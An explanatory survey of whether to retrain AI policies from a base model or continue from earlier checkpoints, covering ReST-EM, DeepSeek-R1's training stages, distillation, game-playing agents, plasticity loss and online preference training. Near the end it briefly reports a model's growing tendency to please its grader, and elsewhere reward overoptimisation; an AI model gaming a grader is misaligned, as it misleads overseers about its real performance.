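In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues simplified the loop and ran it on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem, or 64 to each programming problem. It keeps at most 10 correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate, and fine-tunes the base model on them. The fine-tuned model then generates the solutions for the next iteration, which starts again from the base model and trains only on the new solutions.

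Singh and colleagues adapted their method from Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. ReST fine-tunes several times on each batch of answers, each time raising the score an answer needs to be included, and it continues from the last iteration's model. Singh and colleagues returned to the base model instead to limit drift, which they expected would make the model lose abilities outside the trained task.

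They compared restarting from the base model with continuing from the previous round's model, using a PaLM 2 model trained on APPS, a set of programming problems. The two methods gave similar scores on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in training.

A short calculation suggests why. If r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the kept solutions follow the distribution

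q(y) = p(y) · r(y) / Z

where p is the model that wrote them and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Supervised training fits the next model to q. With enough data and training, it would reach q from any starting checkpoint, so the choice should matter little on the trained problems. But q covers only those problems. On everything else the model keeps the behaviour of its starting checkpoint, plus any side effects of training. A continued model collects side effects from every iteration, and a restarted one has them only from the last.

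This is among the most direct evidence for restarting, but it comes from one model and one small dataset. Most of the gain on APPS came in the first iteration, when both versions presumably still started from the base model. Further iterations lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on only 2,342 training problems. So restarting may have helped mainly by limiting the damage from those later iterations.

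Repeating the loop helped on mathematics, where there were 7,500 problems. The largest model solved 41% of test problems after the second iteration and 41.9% after the third. When the researchers instead drew three times as many solutions from the base model and trained once, the model solved 40.3%, so the later solutions were slightly more useful than a larger number of early ones. The complete procedure also caused no major loss on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks.

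A smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on the larger model's solutions than on its own, probably in part because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

### DeepSeek-R1's sequence of checkpoints

In the best-known case, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek returned to the same base model twice during training, each time with better data.

The first run began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning with no supervised stage before it. Programs checked the answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. After 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy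 every 400 steps, because the policy would move far from a fixed reference over thousands of steps.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek used its reasoning as training data but did not continue training from its weights. R1-Zero answered several thousand questions, and DeepSeek filtered out wrong or unreadable answers. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this "cold-start" set to produce a checkpoint called Dev1.

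DeepSeek then trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, adding a reward for staying in one language. The result, Dev2, was the only intermediate checkpoint to continue from the previous one's weights. Dev2 generated several answers to each of many reasoning prompts, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, except those that mixed languages or had long, unbroken paragraphs. This left about 600,000 examples. About 200,000 more covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, and came partly from the data DeepSeek had used for an earlier assistant, DeepSeek-V3.

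DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model again on this combined set of 804,745 examples to produce Dev3. DeepSeek's training settings specify that both supervised stages started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this stage as further training of the previous checkpoint. A final stage of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

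| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training started from | Base | Base | Dev1 | Base | Dev3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 92.8% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
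| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

How much of the stronger model's gains survived each return to the base model seems to have depended on the amount of data. With a few thousand examples, Dev1 kept about 70% of R1-Zero's gain on AIME over the base model. DeepSeek attributes the loss to the small dataset. With 600,000 reasoning examples, Dev3 matched or slightly beat Dev2 on AIME, Codeforces and GPQA, even though it didn't start from Dev2's weights. A student can beat its teacher here because it trains only on the teacher's successes. Implanted traits also survived better when each new model trained on more answers from the previous one.

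The transfer wasn't complete. Dev3 did worse than Dev2 on C-Eval and on a test of obscure facts, although R1 later recovered on both. R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The reward for using one language may explain part of this gap, since it slightly lowered a smaller model's coding scores in a separate test.

No stage trains Dev2 itself on the 800,000 examples, so the table can't show whether going back to the base model was better than continuing. It does show that going back lost little performance, and it took little compute as well. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, and creating the supervised data took 5,000. Everything from Dev1 to R1, including both supervised runs and both later stages of reinforcement learning, took 41,000. Most of the compute went into discovering how to solve the problems, and DeepSeek could store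 those discoveries as text. It also passed them on to six smaller Qwen and Llama models by fine-tuning on the same examples, which it could not have done by copying weights.

### Preferences at the end

The final stage used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It trained a second reward model on answers labelled safe or unsafe.

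This stage brought the largest gains on chat tests. R1's score rose by 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard result probably overstates the improvement, since DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with the Arena-Hard prompt. But a week after its release, R1 also shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

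DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because longer training against the helpfulness model led to overoptimisation. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The order of the stages also gave some protection, because Dev2 wrote the reasoning examples before any of these checkpoints had trained against a preference reward model. Habits learned from that reward therefore couldn't pass through the examples to Dev3.

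### Retraining on samples gathered along the way

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, made a similar return, using a preference reward. The alignment tax is the loss of abilities a model had before preference training. They took a 3-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on conversations and trained it by repeated rejection sampling on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each iteration, the current model trained on the best of its 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. The reward rose over the iterations, while translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

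To test ways of preventing this loss, they trained until the reward settled, gathered the winning answers from the whole run, and went back to the starting checkpoint. They then trained that checkpoint on the gathered answers with an added safeguard, such as a penalty on changes to the weights. The continued model found good answers with far fewer samples than the starting checkpoint would have needed, and its weights could then be discarded. Using answers from the whole run also kept early ones in the data, much as Meta did after Llama 2 got worse at rhyming.

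Lin and colleagues always combined this return with a safeguard, so their results don't measure the effect of the return alone. All the safeguards reduced forgetting but also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave the best trade-off and beat nearly all the alternatives. This resembles the last step of WARP, and it suggests that a developer can recover some lost abilities by moving the weights only part of the way back.

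### Distilling specialists into one model

In 2026 several developers split the strong model into many. They train separate specialists in areas such as coding, mathematics and conversation, and then combine them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student, which will become the released model, answers a prompt. The specialist for that kind of prompt then gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. At each token, the student minimises

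KL( p_student ‖ p_teacher )

Summed over an answer, this divergence is the penalty from ordinary RLHF, with the teacher as the reference model and the reward removed. It penalizes a student mainly for writing what the teacher wouldn't. Suppose a teacher considers two words equally likely. A student that always picks the first has a divergence of 0.69. If the teacher instead gives the two words probabilities of 99.999% and 0.001%, and the student gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.83.

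DeepSeek-R1's supervised stages trained on text written by another model, so the student was never trained on what to do after its own mistakes. Here, the teacher corrects the student's own answers, but this works poorly if the two models are too different. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes measuring how many of their most likely next tokens match, because the teacher's corrections are harder to use when few do. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) credits its efficient, stable distillation to the student having already learned the basics of all four target areas.

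This favours starting from a later checkpoint than the base model. In *Motif 3* (2026), the student starts from the general SFT model and learns from seven specialists. This stage has no reward for correct answers and no separate penalty for moving away from a reference model. The student benefits from the specialists' reinforcement learning only by learning from their output probabilities. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that teachers are often branches of a single SFT checkpoint, each trained by reinforcement learning in one area. Its own five specialists all descend from an instruction-tuned Qwen model that handles images and text, though by different routes. A shared origin gives them the same vocabulary, which token-by-token distillation needs.

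A developer can train one specialist model on human preferences and others on different skills. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve teachers, including one for human preference, one for safety and one for knowing when not to answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes two, an agentic expert for reasoning and multi-step tasks and an alignment expert for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Training them separately lets a developer redo the preference training without repeating the rest, and test each expert before combining them.

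The drawback of on-policy distillation is that the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities, so developers have no teacher-written answers to inspect. DeepSeek and Meta could delete unwanted examples before they retrained the base model. With on-policy distillation, the teacher's unwanted behavior is probably harder to filter out, and developers would have to fix the teacher or change which prompts it supervises.

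*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), from October, removes the student's training altogether for specialists that share a base model. Each layer of a network contains linear maps, which multiply an input x by a matrix of weights. If teacher k uses the matrix W_k, one can look for the single matrix W whose outputs are closest to every teacher's on that teacher's own inputs. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

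W = (Σ W_k C_k) · (Σ C_k)⁻¹

where C_k is the average of x·xᵀ over teacher k's inputs. With a single weight instead of a matrix, two teachers with weights 1 and 3 and average squared inputs of 1 and 4 would give (1 × 1 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 2.6, where a plain average would give 2. The merged weight lies closer to that of the teacher whose inputs are larger.

The method needs only a few hundred answers from each teacher to estimate C_k. In the experiments, the merged model was more accurate on average than either of its two teachers. The developer doesn't have to choose a starting checkpoint for the merged model, although the teachers still need a common one. If the student differs from the teachers in size or architecture, the developer still has to train it.

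## Reusing earlier computation in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents for games and robots also have to decide what to keep from one agent to the next. They usually have no pretrained model to go back to, so restarting means training from random weights, which repeats far more computation than restarting an assistant does. Some have therefore looked for ways to reuse old agents, and others have studied when old weights do harm.

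### The case against starting from nothing

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) object in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* to the common practice of training each new agent from random weights even when a good agent for the same task already exists. Running one algorithm five times on each of more than 50 Atari games takes over 1,000 days of GPU time, and reproducing AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft, would cost several million dollars. The largest projects reuse earlier agents, but with improvised methods that rarely work in other projects.

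"Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning" proposes that a new agent should start with what an earlier agent produced, such as its weights, its policy or the data it collected. The simplest way is to load the old weights and keep training, but this works only if the new agent has the same network architecture. The paper therefore studies a harder case, in which an existing policy (the teacher) helps train a different kind of agent (the student), which then continues learning without the teacher.

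The student is value-based, meaning it learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The teacher supplies only action probabilities, so the student can't copy values from it.

Agarwal and colleagues want a method that works regardless of the network and algorithm used for the teacher. The student must stop relying on the teacher partway through training, since otherwise each generation would depend on all earlier ones. The method must also take less computation and less experience than training from scratch.

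### The QDagger loss

Their method, QDagger, minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = average of (Q(s, a) − r − γ · max Q̄(s′, a′))² + λ · average of (−Σ π_T(a|s) · log π(a|s))

The first term is the ordinary loss for learning Q. After taking action a, the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′. Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network predicted 10 points for moving left, the move earned 2, and the best estimate from the new position is 7. With γ at 0.99, the prediction should have been 2 + 6.93 = 8.93, so the squared error is about 1.14. (The experiments usually add up the rewards from several steps before using an estimate.)

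The second term pulls the student towards the teacher's policy, π_T. To compare the two policies, QDagger converts the student's Q-values into probabilities, making each action's probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ sets how strongly the student favours the action with the highest Q-value. If the teacher moves left 90% of the time and right 10%, this term is 0.69 for a student that chooses evenly, 0.33 for one that matches the teacher, and 2.08 for one with the two probabilities reversed.

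The student first trains to minimise this loss on data the teacher collected. It then plays for itself, and the teacher's probabilities show what the teacher would have done in the situations the student reaches. Meanwhile λ falls to zero, either steadily or as the student's score approaches the teacher's, leaving only the first term.

### Atari, a humanoid and balloons

For the main test, Agarwal and colleagues trained a teacher on 10 Atari games for 400 million frames each, which took a week per run. The student trained for only 10 million frames, with the teacher's help for the first 6 million. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, a student trained from scratch reached about 0.39.

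Among existing methods, mixing the teacher's data into the student's own barely helped, and having the teacher play the first part of each game didn't help at all. Pretraining on the teacher's data recovered about half of the teacher's performance. Two methods that imitate the teacher more closely lost much of their gain once the teacher was removed, perhaps because imitation can rank the actions correctly without making Q predict reward accurately. QDagger was the only method whose average passed the teacher's within 10 million frames, and it beat the teacher in 75% of runs.

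They then repeated several years of Atari research, reusing earlier work at each step. Starting from the weights of an early agent, they switched to a better optimiser and trained for 20 million frames. This matched an agent trained from scratch for 400 million frames and took hours instead of a week. They then used QDagger to transfer the result to a much larger network with a newer algorithm. The new agent outperformed its teacher within 5 million frames. An agent trained from scratch needed about 100 million frames to match the new agent's performance at 50 million.

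The advantage didn't always last. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, a student with a teacher scored higher for the first 10 million steps than one trained from scratch, but after that the two scored about the same. Continuing to train the teacher's weights eventually made it perform worse.

The third test was steering stratospheric balloons, which can only rise, sink or hold their height, so the agent has to find winds blowing the right way. The teacher had trained for 40 days on a simulator built for real balloons. Three other agents trained for 10 to 12 hours. None matched the teacher from scratch, but with its help one did and another, which had a memory, surpassed it. Training the teacher's own weights further worked even better. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because those weights had learned from a wider range of regions than the test covered. If so, some of what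 the teacher had learned wasn't passed on through its policy and data.

### Dependence on the teacher

A student's performance depends on its teacher. Two Atari teachers with similar scores but different training histories produced students that performed differently, although QDagger outperformed the same competing methods with both teachers. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same teacher and data throughout.

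Reproducing a result from the beginning is harder because it means rebuilding the teacher, and the teacher's own teacher if it had one, which could take more computation than ordinary training from scratch. Agarwal and colleagues answer that hardly anyone retrains a published language model before building on it, and they released their own agents and data so that others could start from them. They also warn that reuse could pass on biases and other unwanted traits.

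Because λ fades, QDagger can use the old policy to speed up early learning without letting it limit later performance. In a test with the larger Atari network, a student that only imitated its teacher did about as well as the teacher. With a constant λ, a student that also learned from reward did better but soon stopped improving, while the one with a fading λ kept improving. Permanently pulling an agent towards an old policy limits it in much the same way as a fixed reference model limits an assistant.

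### OpenAI Five

Unlike most game researchers, OpenAI kept training one set of weights for almost a year. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, by playing against itself. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019, when it beat the world champions.

During those ten months the game's publisher released new versions, and the team kept adding game features, observations and network layers. Such changes can alter the size of a layer or the meaning of an input, so the old weights no longer fit. The team's solution, which they called surgery, was to build a new network that plays as the old one did:

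π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

The changed model can behave exactly like the old one when the team adds an input or widens a layer. If a new input's weights start at zero, for example, the input has no effect until training changes them. After other changes, the model behaved only approximately like the old one. The team made such changes more than twenty times, including once just eight days before the championship match.

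Afterwards they trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final game version, network and code.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Carried through over 20 changes | Random |
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | 150 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level.

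Rerun had advantages besides its new weights, so this result is weaker evidence against reusing old weights than it looks. Rerun used the best settings from the start, while much of OpenAI Five's training went into versions of the game and the code that the team later replaced. OpenAI Five also trained for only about 17 days on the final version of the game. There was only one run of each kind, and nobody trained a third agent that continued from OpenAI Five's weights for another 150 petaflop/s-days.

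The team also could not have started with Rerun, because they learned its settings from the ten months before it. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months, though they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. Their experience suggests that it is better to carry weights over while a design is still changing and restart once it has settled. The ABot-ER team did nearly the reverse. They restarted from the pretrained model when they changed their conventions and continued from their existing weights through small adjustments. Restarting lost them much less progress because they had a pretrained model to return to.

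### When old weights hurt

The clearest evidence that a trained network can be a poor starting point comes from image recognition. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained one network on half of a set of images and then on the whole set, and another on the whole set from random weights. Both learned the training images perfectly, but on new images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, the first was right 74.4% of the time and the second 78.0%. On a harder collection with 100 categories, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. On images of house numbers, an easier task, the two networks did almost equally well.

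Even a few passes over the first half of the data made the final network worse. Ash and Adams found settings that closed the gap, but training then took as long as starting from scratch, apparently because the network had to forget what it had learned. They also found that new images produced much larger updates than familiar ones, and suspected that this imbalance contributed to the problem.

Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, multiplying by 0.6 gave the same accuracy as restarting but took much less time. The interpolation that Wolf and colleagues tested is similar but shrinks the weights towards an earlier checkpoint instead of zero.

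These findings apply more directly to reward models than to policies. A reward model that continues from last round's weights and trains on the old comparisons plus a new batch is like the network that was trained on half the images first. Ziegler, Wolf and their colleagues all started each new reward model from a language model, which avoids the problem. The language model has also been trained already, but Ash and Adams found that earlier training on a related task often helps when the new dataset is small, and most comparison datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets.

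Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in agents. They called it primacy bias, a tendency to learn too much from early experience, which then hinders later learning. In an extreme test, they updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience and then trained it normally. It hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps.

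A second test examined whether the problem lay in the agent's weights or its data. The researchers gave all the experience of an agent that was failing because it had made too many updates per step to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible score, so the failing agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it. Restarting an assistant is similar, in that last round's policy is discarded but the new one trains on the comparisons that policy helped to collect.

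Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the agent's network, or the whole network if it was small, while keeping the agent's stored experience. This raised average scores by 26% on Atari and by 31% and 34% for two algorithms on simulated robots. Performance fell after each reset but soon recovered. Resets made little difference on tasks where the agent was already doing well. Erasing the stored experience as well was very harmful.

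### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning in general, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knew. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks that each involved telling two kinds of object apart. On early tasks the networks were right up to 88% of the time. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, although the tasks were no harder.

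In another experiment, researchers added five new image categories at a time. A network that continued from its old weights did better at first than one retrained from scratch, but it fell behind after 40 categories and was 5% less accurate at 100. Continuing from old weights may therefore look harmless, or even helpful, for a few rounds before the damage appears.

They also tested PPO, the algorithm that Anthropic and Meta used for their assistants, on a simulated ant learning to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the ant adapted less and less well. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Most units in the network had become nearly inactive. Penalising large weights helped, as did a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units.

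A new reward model in each round changes a policy's task, somewhat like a new floor changes the ant's task. But the ant's network was small, began with random weights and trained for tens of millions of steps. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most plasticity loss in simulated robots happens very early in training, and that the loss after each later reset is smaller. A language model is well past that early stage when preference training begins.

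### Tests on language models

Language models can lose plasticity too, but only after a great deal of training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how fast a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model's copies eventually learned it more slowly, but the slowdown began later in larger models. The formula they fitted predicts that it begins at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. These predictions are a long extrapolation from the small models, and the measured changes were only a percent or two. They are consistent with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found that billion-parameter models became harder to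 fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

If pretraining causes most of the loss, restarting from the pretrained model won't undo it. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) argues that pretraining can also leave a model with poor representations of rare cases, which later reinforcement learning explores too little. Larger models may be less affected. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) finds that they can work around the parameters already used for early data, although primacy bias still impaired models of up to about a billion parameters.

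Too much supervised training has a clearer effect. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes over the data, then ran the same reinforcement learning on both versions.

| Starting checkpoint | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, after moving weights back towards the base model | 5.4 | 17.5 |

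The longer-trained model was better at first but gained less, because it put almost all its probability on a single next word and so explored few alternatives. For the last row, the researchers averaged its weights with the base model's and reset a small set of neurons to their original values. The averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0. A checkpoint's score therefore doesn't reliably show how much it can still learn. NVIDIA started from an earlier checkpoint in Llama-Nemotron for the same reason. But 32 passes is extreme, and on an 8-billion-parameter model the longer-trained version finished only about one point behind.

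A test with preference training gives weaker support for going back to the initial model. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using each batch of prompts three times. Before each use, they moved some of the weights, by default one type of matrix in the attention layers, partway back to their initial values. With those matrices moved halfway back, the model scored 43.0% on grade-school mathematics and 37.9% on a harder set, compared with 41.7% and 36.1% with no reset. Resetting them completely was worse than not resetting them (38.3% and 35.3%), as was moving every layer back. But after a reset the model trained only on the current batch, so it could not relearn from older data as a model restarted on all the accumulated comparisons could.

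There is also evidence that earlier reinforcement learning can make later learning faster. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes training copies of a language model on a game. Some copies got rewards that depended on their own answers, and others got the same rewards whatever they answered. The first group then learned a new task faster than the second, which learned it about as fast as copies that had received no reward. A policy from a previous round has already been trained with rewards that depended on its answers, so it might learn from the next round faster than the SFT model would.

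On this evidence, loss of plasticity is a weaker reason to restart an assistant than overoptimisation or inherited faults. Preference rounds are short compared with the training in most of these experiments, and none of the experiments follows a large assistant through many rounds.

### What a restarted assistant keeps

Agarwal and colleagues' complaint about wasted computation mostly doesn't apply to a restarted assistant. The assistant keeps its pretraining and all the human comparisons, and it often learns from answers that earlier versions wrote. It discards only the changes that past rounds of policy training made to the weights.

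| Scheme | Weights kept | Data kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, as for Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Pretrained model with context distillation | All comparisons | Past policy updates |
| Restart with earlier answers, as for Llama 3 | Pretrained model | Comparisons and selected answers | Past policy updates, except what the answers pass on |
| Continuation, as in RLHF Workflow | Latest policy | Some or all comparisons | No weights, though new training may overwrite old skills |
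| Interpolation, as tested by Wolf and colleagues | SFT model plus part of each round's change | Comparisons | The rest of each change |
| QDagger | None | The teacher's recent experience | The teacher's weights, and later its advice |
| Periodic resets, as tested by Nikishin and colleagues | Early layers or none | Stored experience | Later layers or the whole network |
| OpenAI Five | All that could fit the new network | Almost none, since it played new games | Very little of the policy |
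| Rerun | None | None | Everything except the code and settings |

Of the methods for games, periodic resets are the most like an assistant restart, because they keep the data and discard the policy. Following QDagger, a developer could start a round from the SFT model with a penalty for departing from last round's policy, then remove the penalty partway through. The new policy would catch up faster than after a plain restart and would have time to move away from its predecessor's mistakes, though it might pick up some of them early on.

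Training can also save computation by reusing old attempts at a problem without teaching the model to imitate them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes giving a model the start of a correct solution from earlier sampling and using reinforcement learning to train it to finish the solution. On hard problems, this reached a given training reward twice as fast as fine-tuning on the old solutions before reinforcement learning, even counting the computation used to find them. The final reward was three times as high. The problems had checkable answers, which makes it easy to tell which old attempts are worth keeping.

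### The price of a restart

The cost of restarting from a base model depends on the amount of post-training to repeat, which varies widely. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open 32-billion-parameter model, gives a total training cost of about $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine days, with each stage run several times to find good settings, but pretraining used most of the GPU hours.

The same report gives a cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek-R1 was built on. At $2 per GPU hour, that is about 2.8 million hours. All of R1's training and data generation took about 5% of that, and the part after R1-Zero took less than 2%, so a restart is a minor expense by comparison.

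Post-training has since come to take a much larger share of training compute for some models. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an agency's blog post, the coding company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got its gains over 18 months from post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

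If all of post-training costs 5% as much as pretraining, six rounds that each start from the base model add 30% to the cost of pretraining. If it costs as much as pretraining, they add 600%. But a later analysis by Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, so even an expensive restart may cost less than the experiments around it.

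Developers can also avoid most of the computation by restarting from a later point. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on preference rewards only at the very end, so a developer with new comparisons could save the checkpoint from just before then and start each round from it, repeating the preference training but not the long training on reasoning. This would remove whatever the policy had learned from earlier preference rewards but keep any habit from the reasoning stage, including the tendency to please a grader that Højmark and colleagues found growing in o3.

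## One continuous run compared with periodic retraining

The total computation needed for restarts also depends on how often a developer restarts. If every restart retrains on all the comparisons so far, each one takes longer than the last. The alternative is to keep one reward model and one policy and adjust both as comparisons arrive, as Christiano and colleagues did with game-playing agents in 2017. Asghari, Chute and colleagues tried both approaches on a language model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a March 2026 report from Google DeepMind. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their best continuous run matched a conventional run that used 200,000. But much of this gain probably came from choosing which answers to compare, and the experiment provides little evidence about restarts themselves.

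### Four ways to use 200,000 choices

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. A reward model simulated the human choices. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored two answers, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and chose between them at random with that probability, so it sometimes picked the answer with the lower score. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. Each prompt got one comparison, and the comparisons came in batches of 64.

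| Method | Source of the compared answers | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | SFT model | Trained once, on all the choices | Trained once, from the SFT model |
| Periodic | SFT model, then the newest policy | Retrained from its first weights every 400 batches, on all choices so far | Retrained from the SFT model every 400 batches |
| Online | Current policy | Adjusted after every batch | Adjusted after every batch |
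| Online with chosen comparisons | Current policy, using the pair the reward model is least sure about | As above, with extra parts that estimate uncertainty | Adjusted after every batch |

The periodic method is essentially Anthropic's weekly scheme. The researchers measured each policy's win rate by having it answer 1,000 new prompts and averaging the simulator's probability of preferring the policy's answers to the SFT model's. The policies trained against their own smaller reward models, so exploiting those models' errors wouldn't raise the win rate.

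### Why continuous runs collapsed

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then rapidly got worse, a pattern Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". In their tests, going back to a checkpoint from before the decline and delaying the decline with a lower learning rate both gave a lower win rate than a small change to the update rule.

Each policy update uses a pair of answers to one prompt, Y and Y′. If p is the reward model's probability that Y beats Y′, the basic update to the policy's weights is

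(p − ½) · ∇ log π(Y) − β · Σ π̄(y) · ∇ log(π̄(y)/π(y))

The direction ∇ log π(Y) makes Y more likely, so the first term raises the probability of Y if the reward model favours it and lowers it otherwise. The sum runs over the tokens y of the answer, each given the text before it, and pulls the policy towards the reference model π̄. The reference model's weights θ̄ are a running average of the policy's weights θ, with η between 0 and 1:

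new θ̄ = η · old θ̄ + (1 − η) · θ

As in WARP, the reference trails behind the policy instead of staying at the SFT model.

Training uses each pair in both orders. Swapping the answers turns p into 1 − p, so the two signals are p − ½ and ½ − p, which sum to zero. Together they reward only a wider gap between the two answers. The policy can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either.

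The remedy, called an affirmative nudge, adds a small positive constant ε to every signal, making it p − ½ + ε. If p is 0.7 and ε is 0.05, the signals change from +0.2 and −0.2 to +0.25 and −0.15. The nudge amounts to a little supervised training on both answers, which keeps probability on text the policy already writes.

Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't explain why. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, had worked out the effect of such a constant a year earlier. They point out that training against a bad answer has no natural end, because the objective keeps improving as the answer's probability approaches zero. If a policy trains only on fresh samples of its own answers, the problem corrects itself, since an answer that becomes rare stops turning up. With answers from another source, the pressure continues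 and can wreck the model. Adding ε to every reward is equivalent to adding the penalty

ε · KL(μ ‖ π)

where μ is the distribution of the training answers. When the policy trains on an ordinary sample of its own answers, μ equals π and the constant has no effect on average.

The nudge matters in the online runs even though their answers are fresh, probably because those answers differ from an ordinary sample in two ways. First, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of them as well as the pair sent for comparison. A very bad answer that the policy gives 1% of the time would appear in about 2% of random pairs but about 15% of sets of 16, and training would make it less likely each time. Second, the sampler draws only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so training doesn't directly correct any probability that shifts to other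 tokens.

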